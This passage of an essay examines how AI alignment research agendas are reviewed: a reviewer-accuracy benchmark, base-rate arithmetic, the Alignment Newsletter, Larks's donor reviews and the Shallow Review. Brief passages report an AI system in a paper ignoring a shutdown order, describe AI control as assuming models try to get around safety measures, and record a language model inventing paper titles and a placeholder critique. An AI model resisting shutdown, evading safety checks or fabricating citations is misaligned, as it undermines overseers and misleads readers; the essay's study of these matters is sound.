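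The experts were still better at telling real improvements from random variation, which matters to a reviewer. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another model in the test, rarely repeated an experiment to check.

TasteVal doesn't show donors that Opus 5.5 can choose alignment agendas. Its conditions are close to ideal for learning, since a score usually arrives in under ten minutes and shows clearly whether the last idea helped. Jaffe and Sherburn also say they don't test the choice of which problems are worth solving. None of the submissions they examined contained a component new to the literature, whereas several alignment agendas depend on someone inventing one.

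On four of the tasks, the researchers hid the scoring method and asked two models to work out for themselves what progress would look like. Both models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the human experts had been able to see the score.

In TasteVal's harder version, a correct score existed but the models couldn't see it. Alignment researchers may have no such score when they judge an agenda meant to control systems that nobody has built. Baig and colleagues' results also suggest that models are weaker than researchers at this kind of judgment. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, correctly predicted researchers' clearest preferences between safety proposals 60% of the time, and they estimate that other researchers would manage 77%.

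### What praise and dismissal are worth

Suppose that 10 of 100 agendas will eventually pay off, and that a reviewer recognizes 70% of those and rejects 80% of the others. These rates are invented, and seem generous given the evidence above.

| | Pays off | Doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praised | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Dismissed | 3 | 72 | 75 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Of the 25 agendas the reviewer praises, 7 succeed, or 28%. Most fail even though the reviewer is good at the job, because there are so many more bad agendas than good ones to misjudge. The praise is still valuable because a donor who funds 25 agendas would get 2.5 successes on average by picking at random, but gets 7 by following the reviewer.

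Of the 75 dismissed agendas, 3 would have paid off, or 4%. A dismissal is therefore right 96% of the time, but dismissing agendas at random would be right 90% of the time, because 90% of all agendas fail. The three are also 30% of all the good agendas. If every funder follows this reviewer, the field loses them, and probably nobody will find out, because the work that would reveal the mistake doesn't get done without funding.

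How much this matters depends on what a success is worth. If each agenda costs $1 million, a praised agenda is worth funding when a success is worth more than about $3.6 million, and a dismissed one only when a success is worth more than $25 million. A donor who thinks a success could help prevent a catastrophe would value it far above $25 million. That donor should treat a dismissal as a reason to fund other agendas first, not as proof that the dismissed agenda is worthless.

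A second reviewer helps if their mistakes are independent of the first one's. With two reviewers of equal skill, an agenda that both praise has a 58% chance of paying off, and one that both dismiss has a 1.5% chance. If they disagree, the chance is 13%, which is close to what it was before either review. If the second reviewer belongs to the same school of thought and makes the same mistakes, their opinion adds no information.

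The figures also depend on how common success is. If only 2 agendas in 100 succeed, less than 7% of those the same reviewer praises will succeed. People who disagree about how hard alignment is should therefore disagree about how much to trust a recommendation, even if they think equally well of the reviewer.

### Keeping score

None of these studies compares alignment reviewers' past judgments of research agendas with how those agendas turned out. Data on NIH grants, conference papers and benchmark results are only substitutes for such a record, so nobody can use them to calculate the true values of the 70% and 80% assumed in the example.

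Reviewers could start keeping a record of their predictions now. "Promising" is too vague to score, so a reviewer would have to write something like "I give a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 a major AI company will be using this method on its best model, and that the method will have caught a problem other checks missed." Reviewers would also have to make predictions about the agendas they dismiss, because otherwise the record couldn't show which good work they turned down.

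Counting correct verdicts would rank the reviewer in the example, who is right about 79 agendas out of 100, below someone who dismissed all of them and was right about 90. A better measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the outcome, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. Someone who knows only that a tenth of agendas succeed, and says 10% every time, scores 0.090. The reviewer, who says 28% for praised agendas and 4% for dismissed ones, scores 0.079.

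That is a real but small advantage, and reviewers would need around 250 scored verdicts to distinguish it reliably from luck. A field with a few dozen agendas can't supply that many quickly. Reviewers would do better to make several smaller predictions about each agenda, such as whether an experiment will replicate or whether a method will work on the next generation of models. They would get feedback sooner, though skill at these predictions might not extend to judging the agenda as a whole.

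Dismissed agendas are the hardest to evaluate, because most never get the money to produce a result. Some people have proposed that science funders award grants by lottery after removing the obviously deficient applications. An alignment fund could similarly spend a small part of its budget on agendas chosen at random from those its reviewers had turned down. Most of that money would probably go to work that fails, but the fund would learn how often its reviewers dismiss something good.

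## Two reviews written by one person: the Alignment Newsletter and Larks's annual comparison

From 2018 to 2022, most alignment researchers probably read the Alignment Newsletter. Rohin Shah started it as a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and kept writing it after he moved to DeepMind. He summarized recent papers and forum posts and gave his opinion of them. From 2016 to 2021, a writer with a background in institutional investment who goes by Larks published a yearly comparison of the organizations working on AI risk, as a guide for donors.

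Both reviews have stopped, but each is still a useful record of one person choosing and judging a field's research, because Shah and Larks wrote frankly about their methods and the flaws in them.

### How each of them chose

The newsletter grew out of a CHAI seminar, where someone suggested that members take turns finding new research for one another. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah (2019) explains that he already did this for himself and offered to do it for everyone. He found articles through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a site for finding preprints. Nobody could have repeated this search. By 2019 Shah was struggling with it himself because Twitter kept showing him attention-grabbing posts and Arxiv Sanity had nearly stopped working for him, so he asked his readers where else to look.

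He also worried that he would soon have too much to cover. By 2021 the field had grown a lot, but he was summarizing fewer articles per issue, at greater length. His views had settled, and he now chose articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of alignment. He thought other researchers would probably pick quite a different set, especially of academic papers. He told readers that the newsletter had become a poorer overview of the field, though he still considered it a fairly good one.

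A subscriber who noticed that a paper was missing couldn't tell why. Shah often left out good work on agent foundations because he found it hard to understand. He left out other work because it didn't fit his view of the problem. He also left out work that seemed important to him but not worth telling other researchers about, such as incremental progress on learning from human feedback. He therefore asked readers not to use the newsletter to evaluate people's work, and said this would be a bad method even for someone who deferred to him completely.

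Larks wanted to help donors, so he started from organizations and not from papers. His method went roughly like this:

1. He collected what each organization had published between 1 December of the previous year and 30 November. This let him finish in mid-December, when many Americans decide on their donations.
2. He read the papers that seemed relevant, summarized them and gave his opinion. He usually credited a joint paper to the first author's organization.
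3. He compared the year's output with the organization's budget.
4. He divided its cash and promised funding by its next annual budget, to see how urgently it needed money. For example, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups, had about $2.4 million at the end of 2021 and planned to spend $2 million, so it could last 1.2 years.
5. He decided where to donate himself.

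The first review, for 2016, shows how much judgment went into the third step. Larks named five papers or lines of work as the year's most valuable, and these are the figures for three of the organizations he compared:

| Organization | Spending in 2016 | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | about $1,750,000 | two papers and part of a third |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | about $1,400,000 | one, with DeepMind |
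| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | about $170,000 | none |

Larks was more confident that the Oxford institute's work would be useful, because MIRI's abstract mathematics might be irrelevant to how people build advanced AI. But he thought nobody else would do MIRI's work if MIRI didn't. He gave to both, somewhat more to MIRI, and made a smaller donation to the third organization, whose strategy papers had influenced his own thinking. He couldn't have reached that decision from the table without judging which work was replaceable. He admitted in 2016 that the field had no standard measure of success like the ones evaluators of health charities use, and a year later he wrote that he had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science."

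A reader could check Larks's selection more easily than Shah's, because it had dates and a list of organizations. Someone who suspected a gap could compare an organization's publications page with the review. But Larks used what he called his subjective sense of the task to choose the relevant papers, and he covered small organizations more completely than large ones. In 2021 he warned that CHAI published far more than his sample showed, whereas a group with a single report would get full coverage. This uneven coverage is a serious problem when comparing output with budget, because it makes productive organizations look like worse value than they are.

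He also sorted papers with 21 tags, which he described as unscientific. The tags included both "NearTerm" and "ShortTerm", and he advised readers to try more than one.

Larks concentrated on papers partly because they were easier to measure than outreach. This is an example of the streetlight effect Wentworth describes, in which people look where it is easiest to see, and it caused the most trouble with organizations that kept their research private. Larks saw good reasons for secrecy when a safety result might also help people build more dangerous systems. But donors who fund secret work on trust may get cheated, while refusing to fund it encourages researchers to publish things they shouldn't. In 2020 he decided not to donate to MIRI, which by then published little, although he thought well of its people and of the work it did release.

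### Separating the summary from the verdict

Shah kept his summary of each article separate from his opinion of it, so a reader who disagreed with him could still use the summary. He thought the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. Authors tend to believe in their own work and often write to impress, so a researcher who wasn't involved can give readers a better idea of how much a result matters. He recognized that his own posts lacked this benefit, because no independent researcher was reviewing them for the newsletter.

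Each summary also went into a public spreadsheet. Shah suggested that people think of him as someone who maintained a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers and also sent out a weekly list of changes. The spreadsheet recorded who had written each summary, and the script that turned it into an email reported an error if an entry had an opinion but no summary. Shah advised readers to search the spreadsheet whenever they came across an interesting paper. He used it himself a couple of times a week, often to recall what he had thought of something.

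The spreadsheet contained little from before 2018 and not much on agent foundations. But it kept old opinions where anyone could find them, so a critic could have gone through the 2018 entries a few years later and counted how many of Shah's judgments had held up.

Larks mixed description and opinion in the same paragraph, but he hid his final decision by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "donate" became "qbangr". He asked readers to reach their own conclusions before decoding it. Alex Flint, who writes about alignment and had helped check early drafts of the reviews, admired this and was careful not to reveal the decision when he commented on the 2021 edition.

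The code stopped people from skipping to the end and copying Larks's donations by accident. It can't have made readers very independent, because by then they had read his opinion of every organization in plain English, and his donations were the part of the review that a thoughtful reader could most easily have predicted.

### Silence about weak papers

Larks thought that as AI safety gained money and respect, it also attracted a good deal of poor work. He complained of papers that amount to "just use ML [machine learning] to learn ethics", and he considered ordinary peer review extremely bad at dealing with them. Most researchers ignored such papers; doing so took little effort and offended nobody.

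Larks thought this was a mistake. Bad work can put off talented newcomers and use up scarce funding, and not everyone can recognize it. He had seen people he respected take seriously work he found pointless, and this had happened several times. He had also heard such people argue persuasively that work he admired was very bad, but he learned of their opinions only by chance. Someone without the right friends might never hear them and could waste months on the work.

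After making this case, Larks said he would mostly keep to the convention anyway, because he didn't want to break it alone and he disliked conflict. His only change was to tell readers about it.

Larks was much less gentle with organizations. In 2021 he went through the publications of people who had received AI fellowships in 2018 and 2019 from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field. More than half seemed to have published nothing relevant to AI safety since, and only two had helped write a paper he considered highly relevant. He also criticized the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small projects, because the total on its website was about eight months old and was missing about 55 grants and $3.5 million. Donors got frank criticism of the organizations they might fund, but a researcher choosing what to read couldn't tell whether Larks had left out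 a paper because he thought it was bad.

Shah had a similar policy for different reasons. He kept strong criticism out of the public newsletter and put it in a private version for his colleagues at CHAI. He didn't want to alienate people, and he worried that many readers might adopt a mistaken opinion just because it was his. He also distrusted his first impressions. In 2019 he estimated that if he disliked a paper or research agenda, there was about a 90% chance that he would think better of it after talking to the authors. Two years later he wrote that such conversations almost always raised his opinion of papers he felt lukewarm about.

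Shah took this as evidence that authors have good reasons for their approach that they leave out of the paper. That is plausible, but he had also observed that authors are biased in favor of their own work, and a biased author can be persuasive in conversation. His opinion might have risen just as often for papers he had judged correctly at first. Unlike Li in her study of grant reviewers, he had no independent measure of quality to separate knowledge from bias. But if his opinion nearly always rose, he could have raised his first estimate a little before speaking to anyone.

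Shah acknowledged that holding back criticism made him more likely to give readers a wrong impression. He thought strong disagreements belonged in forum discussions, emails and conversations, where people could answer them. This is reasonable for a newsletter, but it meant that subscribers outside CHAI got less of his judgment than his colleagues did.

### What they told readers about themselves

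In 2016 Larks criticized Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI, partly because of its conflicts of interest, and said that analysts and the people they assess shouldn't normally live in the same house. He disclosed that he had once been an intern at MIRI, had applied for a job at the Oxford institute, and had friends at many of the organizations. A reader who saw that he donated most to MIRI could take the internship into account. In 2020 he added that his wife had done some contract work for Open Philanthropy.

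In the 2021 review, however, Larks wrote that he had built up many conflicts of interest and that another ethical obligation prevented him from disclosing them all individually. He told readers to assume that he could have a conflict over any organization in the review. This warning was honest but of little use to readers. A donor deciding between two organizations needs to know which one the reviewer has ties to, and a warning that covers both gives the donor no reason to adjust the comparison.

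Larks described his reviews as based mainly on public information, which readers could verify. But the encoded part of the 2021 review shows that he gave that year's donation to the Long-Term Future Fund, whose public disclosure he had just criticized. He said that what the fund had told him privately was adequate. His decision therefore depended on private information from a fund with which readers had to assume he had a conflict of interest.

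Shah disclosed a different kind of bias by telling readers that he generally disagreed with the school of thought associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of superintelligent AI. After he joined DeepMind, he also noted that the newsletter gave his personal views and not the company's. In 2019, one commenter had suggested that a small independent organization publish the newsletter, so that readers needn't worry about getting the views of DeepMind or any other employer. Shah thought setting one up would cost a lot for little benefit.

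### Correcting mistakes

Larks sent each organization a draft of what he had written about it, and by 2021 he was doing this with more than 20 organizations. The people who knew the facts best could then correct his errors, although they could also argue for a kinder assessment.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in Cambridge, was the only organization that didn't review Larks's draft about it in 2016, because it was busy with its annual conference. Larks criticized it that year for producing no public research over several years. When Larks repeated the complaint in the next review, the centre's former sole employee replied that its first researcher had arrived only in the autumn of 2015, and that before then he himself had worked there part-time to raise money and get the centre started. On his account, Larks had judged about one year of research as if it were several. The centre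 would probably have caught this if it had checked the draft, but readers didn't get the explanation until a year later.

Readers found other problems after publication. One pointed out in 2017 that Larks had given the wrong employer for a well-known researcher, and Larks corrected it. In 2020, another searched a long report for an argument Larks had attributed to its author and couldn't find it.

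In 2021 Larks also asked each organization which other organization it would most like to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund won easily, and the next most common kind of answer was to fund something that seemed short of money. Larks noted that organizations were likely to name others that were well known and socially central, and that some refused to answer. Some might also have hoped for a grant from the fund, though he thought most of the answers were honest. The poll gave readers some opinions besides his own, but he published only the overall result, so they couldn't see who had chosen what.

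The newsletter went out too often for Shah to circulate a draft to everyone. In the comments on *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, a reader said he would be more likely to comment on a summary if he could correct it before subscribers received it. Shah liked the idea. The newsletter's planned summaries later appeared as comments under the forum posts they described. One of these posts argued that alignment research needs several paradigms inside a larger framework. The summary explained the framework in three steps (define the problem, explore the definitions, then solve it) and stressed that the author was not proposing a paradigm. If the summary was wrong, the author could say so on the same page, and other readers could judge who was right.

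Correcting summaries publicly is better than sharing a private draft because everyone can see what changed and why. It works best for forum posts, whose authors are likely to read the comments. Researchers who publish at conferences might never learn that the newsletter had covered their paper. Public correction also couldn't help people whose articles Shah had passed over, since there was no summary to correct.

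### Feedback, and how the reviews ended

The newsletter had 889 subscribers after one year and 2,443 after three. The share who opened a typical issue fell from just over 50% to about 39%, but the number who opened it rose from around 450 to 950.

Shah didn't know who most of the Alignment Newsletter's subscribers were. In 2019 he estimated that technical and policy researchers working on AI safety could account for only 100 to 200 of them. He looked up 25 subscribers at random and found students, people at AI startups and six researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk. He found it very hard to work out why most of the strangers had subscribed.

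Apart from one colleague he often talked to, someone commented on the newsletter's content about once every three or four weeks. He said he knew of few mistakes, but he put this down to the lack of feedback, not the quality of his work. When he asked for comments, several readers said the newsletter helped them keep up with the field, and one didn't know how else to find all the relevant new papers. These comments show that readers valued the newsletter, but not that he had described or judged the papers correctly, since people who rely on a summary seldom know the paper well enough to find the summary's mistakes.

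One reader asked a better question, whether Shah still thought a year later that the papers he had highlighted were important. Shah answered that his opinions were becoming more stable, mainly because he had started the newsletter when he was new to the field. He considered writing a summary of highlights every 25 issues, partly to check this. Stable opinions can be wrong, but a record of the opinions he had changed would have helped readers decide how much to trust a new one.

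In 2022 Shah apologized for a break of several months, saying he had been busy and a little tired of writing the newsletter. He planned to continue but did not promise an issue every week. The latest issue listed in the audio version, the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, is number 173, from 21 July 2022.

Less than six weeks later, on 30 August, Larks (2022) announced in *Larks's Quick takes* that he would not write a seventh review. He was busy, he had many conflicts of interest, and he no longer needed the project to stay involved in the community. He also thought small donors had less use for it now that large funders supported so much of the field. If a large funder already backs an organization, a small donation may just replace some of the funder's money. If the funder has rejected the organization, the small donor is probably wrong to like it. If the funder has never heard of it, Larks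 probably couldn't help either.

Some readers disagreed. In the replies to *Larks's shortform*, which carried the same announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader suggested hiring a research assistant and argued that the review could now do good by changing large funders' minds. Another thought it might be more valuable than ever because people were making more decisions. On LessWrong, a reader said that he had never cared about the donation advice. He used the reviews to catch up on papers he had missed, and told beginners to read a dozen papers from each year that sounded interesting.

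Larks later described the project as a huge amount of "somewhat painful" work, and he had never been sure how many people it helped. The reviews got a lot of votes, but so did posts that took far less effort. Some donors told him, sometimes years later, that they had benefited, but they usually didn't say how much. The highlight was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, but Larks didn't know of anything Suleyman had done as a result. After Larks had stopped writing the reviews, a representative of Manifund, a charitable funding platform, offered to discuss paying him for past ones or commissioning new ones.

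Guides like these can still find readers. Gasteiger's *Paper Highlights of October 2026*, part of a monthly newsletter on safety research about the most advanced models, describes the publication's choices as "obviously, subjective". The 2023 *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* refers to "the late Larks reviews" and says that, unlike them, it doesn't mainly aim to direct donations.

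### Was it expertise, judgment or labor?

Shah's technical knowledge clearly helped the newsletter. He could explain a paper's key idea to people who worked on something else, and his coverage was thinnest on the topics he knew least about. But the way he spent his time suggests that much of the newsletter's value came from hard work, rather than from expertise as the argument for relying on experts would predict. He said that he could decide in about five minutes, with fairly high accuracy, whether an article belonged in the newsletter. Reading and summarizing took much longer. Shah spent between 700 and 800 hours on the newsletter in its first year, and estimated that 300 to 400 of those hours went to reading and summarizing he would not otherwise have done. Those extra hours were about as much time as he had put into two of his own research projects combined.

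"Accuracy" here probably means agreement with what Shah would have decided after a closer look. It doesn't show that another expert would have chosen the same articles, and Shah expected that they wouldn't.

He also found that other people could do much of the work. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) announced that the newsletter had eight active summarizers, a formal application process and standard procedures, and that everyone who helped could be paid. Shah found it easier than he had expected to train the new contributors to his standard, and they got the newsletter back to a weekly schedule. By 2021 more than half of the contributors had stopped writing summaries, and the rest wrote only occasionally. Shah could have recruited more, but he had decided he wanted a newsletter about his own views, which other people couldn't write for him.

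Larks had much less technical knowledge. He thought technical papers were far more valuable than essays on strategy, but wrote that he could judge the essays more easily "as a non-expert". In 2016 he admitted that he hadn't really followed the mathematics of one MIRI paper, and in later years he told readers that he generally hadn't checked proofs.

Larks's limits as a mathematician sometimes showed. One paper in the 2017 review, about AI systems that learn what people want, gave an example in which the system ignored an order to shut down. Larks questioned the example because the people in it rarely gave a wrong order. The author replied that this was more or less the point, because a system that starts with mistaken assumptions about people's goals can misread even a clear instruction. The author also agreed that the paper could have explained this better, so a stronger mathematician might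 have been confused too.

But Larks's reviews contained things that a technical expert could easily have missed. He noticed that a paper about mesa-optimizers never used the word. His knowledge of economics helped him criticize a scenario in which competition forces AI companies to turn against humanity. He objected that firms under intense competition couldn't afford the expensive defenses it described, and that perfect competition usually benefits customers. Other findings needed no special knowledge. Anyone could have looked up what the Open Philanthropy fellows had published or noticed that a fund's website was out of date, but apparently few people had the patience to do it every year.

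Flint called it heroic just to summarize a year's research, but thought it was far harder to draw general conclusions from the summaries about where the field was going and where donors should give. He praised Larks for not counting papers or using any other simple metric, and thought that reading the papers and forming an overall impression was exactly the right method.

He was less confident about the results. For Flint, the most valuable research has depth, meaning that it really improves our understanding of how to build beneficial AI. He suspected that the papers in the review varied enormously in depth, and he didn't know how to tell quickly which ones had it. He thought it was extremely hard to say, even years later, which papers from 2012 or 2018 had advanced the field.

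This weakens his praise of Larks's method more than he seems to have noticed. If nobody can tell after several years which papers had depth, nobody can tell whether careful reading finds deep papers more often than counting citations does. Careful reading is still the better bet, because a reader can at least spot a bad argument. But neither Larks nor Flint had the feedback that Kahneman and Klein think reliable intuition needs.

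Flint also rejected Larks's theory of how the field would succeed. Larks thought that researchers who solve interesting problems attract more people, who then solve more problems. Flint thought that growth usually makes deep work harder, just as programmers struggle to do careful work in a huge, messy codebase. Another commenter replied that researchers can ignore most of what others publish, and that pressure to publish constantly does more harm. None of them had much evidence, but because Larks had stated his theory, readers who agreed with Flint could correct for it. For example, Larks liked a 2021 overview of safety problems because it gave mainstream researchers an easy way into the field. A reader who shares Flint's view of growth wouldn't count that in the paper's favor.

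In the end both reviewers were tired and short of time. Larks wrote in 2021 that he was spending more of his time collecting scattered information and less analyzing it, and he advertised for a research assistant to send emails, search websites and fill in a spreadsheet. Today the Alignment Journal pays its reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews. A beginner has also used Claude to summarize thousands of papers. Summaries like these would have saved Shah many hours, but they would have helped Larks less, because a database of papers doesn't record how much money an organization has left, why it published nothing last year, or which of its rivals it would fund.

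## The Shallow Review: a team, a software search and editorial decisions

Shah and Larks both ran out of time as the field grew. The Shallow Review, Arb Research's yearly catalogue of technical AI safety work, has reached three editions by dividing the task among a team and using software for part of the search.

Gavin Leech explained in the 2023 edition that nobody can improve how a field allocates its resources without knowing how it allocates them now. He thought that existing maps of alignment were mostly too old, and that people had little shared knowledge of who was doing what, which ideas others had abandoned and which they had only renamed. He included an agenda if he had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. He warned that the list was probably a couple of months behind, because he didn't go to parties, and that it probably contained more than ten false claims.

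| Edition | Links | What got in |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 200 | Agendas Leech had heard of, with someone recently active |
| 2024 | about 300 | Whatever seemed relevant to the authors, after a search of forums, conferences and arXiv |
| 2025 | about 800 | Work that passed a language model's filter and then a manual check, plus many manual additions |

The number of links has probably grown faster than the field. The team says it looked harder in 2025, and according to *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, the field grows by around 20% a year. At that rate, a search as wide as the 2025 one would have found almost 670 links in 2024, more than twice the 300 listed in that year's edition. But 20% may be too low, since Silva and Oduro's counts of conference papers on AI safety roughly doubled each year from 2020 to 2025.

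The wider literature is growing quickly too. *SurveyWeave* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted new arXiv papers in four categories that cover most AI research. The weekly average rose from 580 in the first seven months of 2023 to 1,377 in the same months of 2026, or about 33% a year.

The Shallow Review has been cheap compared with the Alignment Journal. Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* records a $5,000 grant for updating the 2023 edition, on top of smaller donations. The journal expects to spend more than that on reviewers for two papers.

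### How the team made the 2025 edition

The 2025 edition covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. *Methodology* describes roughly these steps:

1. The team collected all arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. It added every Alignment Forum post, every LessWrong post filed under AI, four other people's collections of links (Gasteiger's among them), some conference pages and a year of Twitter.
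2. It drafted a list of agendas from the previous edition, its own knowledge and the first papers it had found.
3. After collecting about 300 links by hand, it wrote software to gather more, extract details such as titles, and sort the links. This produced about 3,300 candidates.
4. A language model filtered the candidates for relevance and assigned them to agendas.
5. The model missed things systematically. The team therefore set the filter to keep doubtful cases, went through everything it kept by hand, and sorted the links again.
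6. Team members divided up about 70 agendas and spent around two hours on each, splitting and merging agendas as they went.
7. They moved agendas with no public output that year to a separate list, and inactive ones to a "Graveyard". For most of these, they first asked the people involved whether they had missed anything.
8. Ten friends in AI safety read the draft of about 80 pages. The team then asked 50 technical researchers for a quick check of the parts they knew best.

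The search depended on what the team already knew. It included "steerability", a word some academics use instead of "alignment", which a newcomer would probably have left out. The team also searched for plain "alignment", which brought in papers on sequence indexing that it had to remove. *Methodology* doesn't explain how the team chose the 120 researchers. Other people chose what went into the four borrowed collections, so anything those people tend to overlook is more likely to be missing from the review too.

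Two hours on each of 70 agendas comes to 140 hours, or about ten minutes per link. Shah spent more than 700 hours on the first year of his newsletter. Arb's editors call their review shallow partly because of the short time per entry.

The published numbers are not quite consistent. The team says in one place that it included about 700 of more than 2,000 links, and in another that it collected more than 3,000 and kept about 800. The manual additions may explain the difference, but a PRISMA flow diagram would have shown whether they do.

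On the other hand, the team published its code and all 3,300 candidates, which is more than most narrative reviewers do. A reader who thinks a paper is missing can look for it among the candidates. If it is there, either the filter or a person rejected it; otherwise, the search probably never found it.

### What the editors decided themselves

The team tried to have AI build the list of agendas from the papers, but the results weren't very good, so people built it. They had to decide what counts as an agenda. *Methodology* allows an agenda to be defined by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Anthropic's work on circuits, the small mechanisms inside a neural network, is a coherent program. But "iterative alignment" has no leader, and many of the people doing it may not think of it as an agenda. Arb had to reconstruct its assumptions.

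These decisions affect who gets noticed. In 2023 many agenda titles included the name of a person or group. One of these agendas was a single researcher's interpretability project with $86,000 in funding. By 2025 the team had made the agendas "less charisma-based" and sorted them more by type of solution. AI control, which Leech had listed in 2023 as a project of the nonprofit Redwood Research, became a general heading that also covers work at several AI companies. Sorting by solution makes it easier to compare approaches to the same problem, but someone working alone on an unusual idea may no longer get an entry.

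The team also guessed how difficult alignment would have to be for each agenda to matter, on a scale from optimistic to worst case. AI control gets "worst-case" because it assumes that models are trying to get around safety measures. These guesses help a donor who already has a view on how difficult alignment is, but they can be wrong. In 2024 the researcher behind Dovetail said that "worst-case" was definitely wrong for his work and that "pessimistic" was closer, and the team changed the rating.

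Deciding that an agenda is dead also takes judgment. The 2024 edition treated OpenAI's superalignment effort, which aimed to build an automated alignment researcher, as partly alive. A reader objected that the team had dissolved and its leaders had left. A co-author replied that related work was continuing at OpenAI and elsewhere. Both were arguably right, because they meant different things by "agenda". *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* notes in its OpenAI entry that the team has no named successor.

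A list of abandoned work is still useful because people rarely publish papers saying they have given up. A literature search would show only that the papers had stopped.

Arb's editors admit that they mostly capture work that is already easy to publish. They also warn that leaving out a paper or researcher is "not strong negative evidence about their relevance". This warning matters to donors, who could mistake a catalogue of 800 links for a complete one.

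The Shallow Review also has a conflict of interest. Arb Research discloses that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the 2025 edition. Coefficient Giving also funds many of the agendas in it. This conflict matters less for a catalogue than it would for a ranking, but the editors still choose which critiques to list.

### Errors that readers caught

AE Studio is a company with an alignment team of about 15 people. An employee pointed out in a comment that its entry in the 2025 edition listed three papers with correct links but invented titles, such as "Learning Representations of Alignment". The entry also cited a nonexistent critique called "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", whose web address contained "example-critique" and was clearly a placeholder. The employee thought a language model had made these up and wondered how many other entries had the same problem.

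The entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* now lists three real papers that the commenter supplied, and its space for critiques is blank. The entry has no note about the change, so readers learn of the mistake only from the comments.

When another reader asked how much AI had helped with the post, an author replied that the team had written all of it, apart from the uses of language models described under methods. Those uses included extracting details from links, which is probably how the false titles got in. The team had limited the models to one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. It also had ten people read the draft and sent a request to 50 specialists, but the false titles remained.

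At least one similar problem remains. The entry on inoculation prompting, a way of training models, credits a paper to Nevan Wichers and others. The entry on synthetic data credits a paper with the same title to Said Boulite and others, so at least one of the credits is wrong. Someone who knows nothing about alignment could find mistakes like this by sorting the published list by title.

The 2024 edition had a different sort of error: it left out an agenda on "social-instinct AGI", which studies how the brain produces social and moral instincts in the hope of building something similar into AI. The agenda's author commented that he had been in the previous edition but not this one, and the team restored the agenda. The 2025 edition lists it as "brainlike-AGI safety", with six outputs from that year. A rule that every agenda in the old list must either reappear or go to the Graveyard would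 have prevented the omission.

Comments don't always fix a problem permanently. In 2023 a reader pointed out that one listed critique was a summary of the agenda it was supposed to criticize. The 2024 review included the same link, and the reader pasted in the same comment. The team responded better when a reader objected that another listed critique gave no reasons. It kept the critique and added a footnote recording the objection, so that later readers could see both.

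Readers are most likely to catch errors about themselves. AE Studio's staff know what they have published, and someone whose agenda was dropped knows it is missing. But a researcher who doesn't read LessWrong may never find out that the review left them out.

Some readers have asked for a version that people can correct all year round. After the 2024 edition, one suggested that researchers update their own entries in a public repository that records every change. An author of the 2025 edition said the team was thinking of making the review "real-time rather than annual", once it had recovered from this one. Neither a real-time version nor a 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, although on the old schedule the year to be covered has only just ended. The team also expects the field to eventually become too big for a manual list at this level of detail, even with help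 from language models.

### Pooling the judgments that authors already make

One possible replacement starts from the fact that researchers review the literature all the time. Most papers have a related-work section, in which the authors choose earlier papers that matter to theirs and explain how they are connected. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InsightRAG*, built a system that collects these judgments and writes a survey from them:

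1. A user describes the topic and gives the system one relevant paper, or lets a language model find one.
2. The system looks for papers that cite the first one, then works backwards through the papers they discuss. It adds a paper only if the citing authors wrote something about it and it fits the topic.
3. It records how authors describe each paper and counts how often they use each description.
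4. It chooses a set of categories, assigns every paper to one of them, and has a language model improve the arrangement.
5. The model writes each section using only the papers assigned to it.

In step 4, the system searches for the arrangement with the highest score. The score is the support for all the categories it keeps, plus the support for each paper's assigned category, minus a penalty λ for every category.

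Suppose six papers cite a paper on debate. Five describe it as a way of supervising very capable AI, and one describes it as game theory. Let λ be 2. If the system keeps only the supervision category, the score is 5 + 5 − 2 = 8. If it keeps both categories and still files the paper under supervision, the score is 5 + 1 + 5 − 4 = 7. It therefore drops game theory, unless other papers in the collection also get that description.

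This is a sensible way to find out how most authors see a field. But the system counts how many authors hold a view without evaluating their arguments, and in a pre-paradigmatic field, the minority may have noticed something important.

Lin and colleagues tested the system on ten computer-science topics that already had human-written surveys. It found 41% of the papers those surveys cited, while none of the other systems found more than 11%. An AI judge rated 95% of its papers as relevant. Experts checked 100 papers that only this system had found and that the human surveys lacked, and accepted 90 as valid related work. So the human surveys had gaps, although the system missed most of what they cited.

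The pooled judgments helped much less with the categories. The language model raised the outlines' quality score from 0.48 to 3.60 and the share of papers in the right place from 26% to 75%. A plain language model without any of this evidence scored 3.24 and also placed 75% of papers correctly. Authors' descriptions were therefore very useful for finding papers, but the language model did most of the organizing. Arb's editors had a worse experience with automatic categories in 2025, perhaps because alignment is harder to divide up or because their model was older.

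Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the survey could contain biases and omissions common to many related-work sections. For example, a search that follows citations between papers could easily miss Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's forum post, so the system would connect their imitation-learning paper with mesa-optimizers only if later papers did.

### Dividing a survey among three agents

SurveyWeave, released on 17 November 2026, imitates the way people rewrite a survey as they learn more about the subject. One AI agent handles the papers, another the outline and a third the text. The agents check one another's work, so one that finds two sections overlapping can send the outline back for revision.

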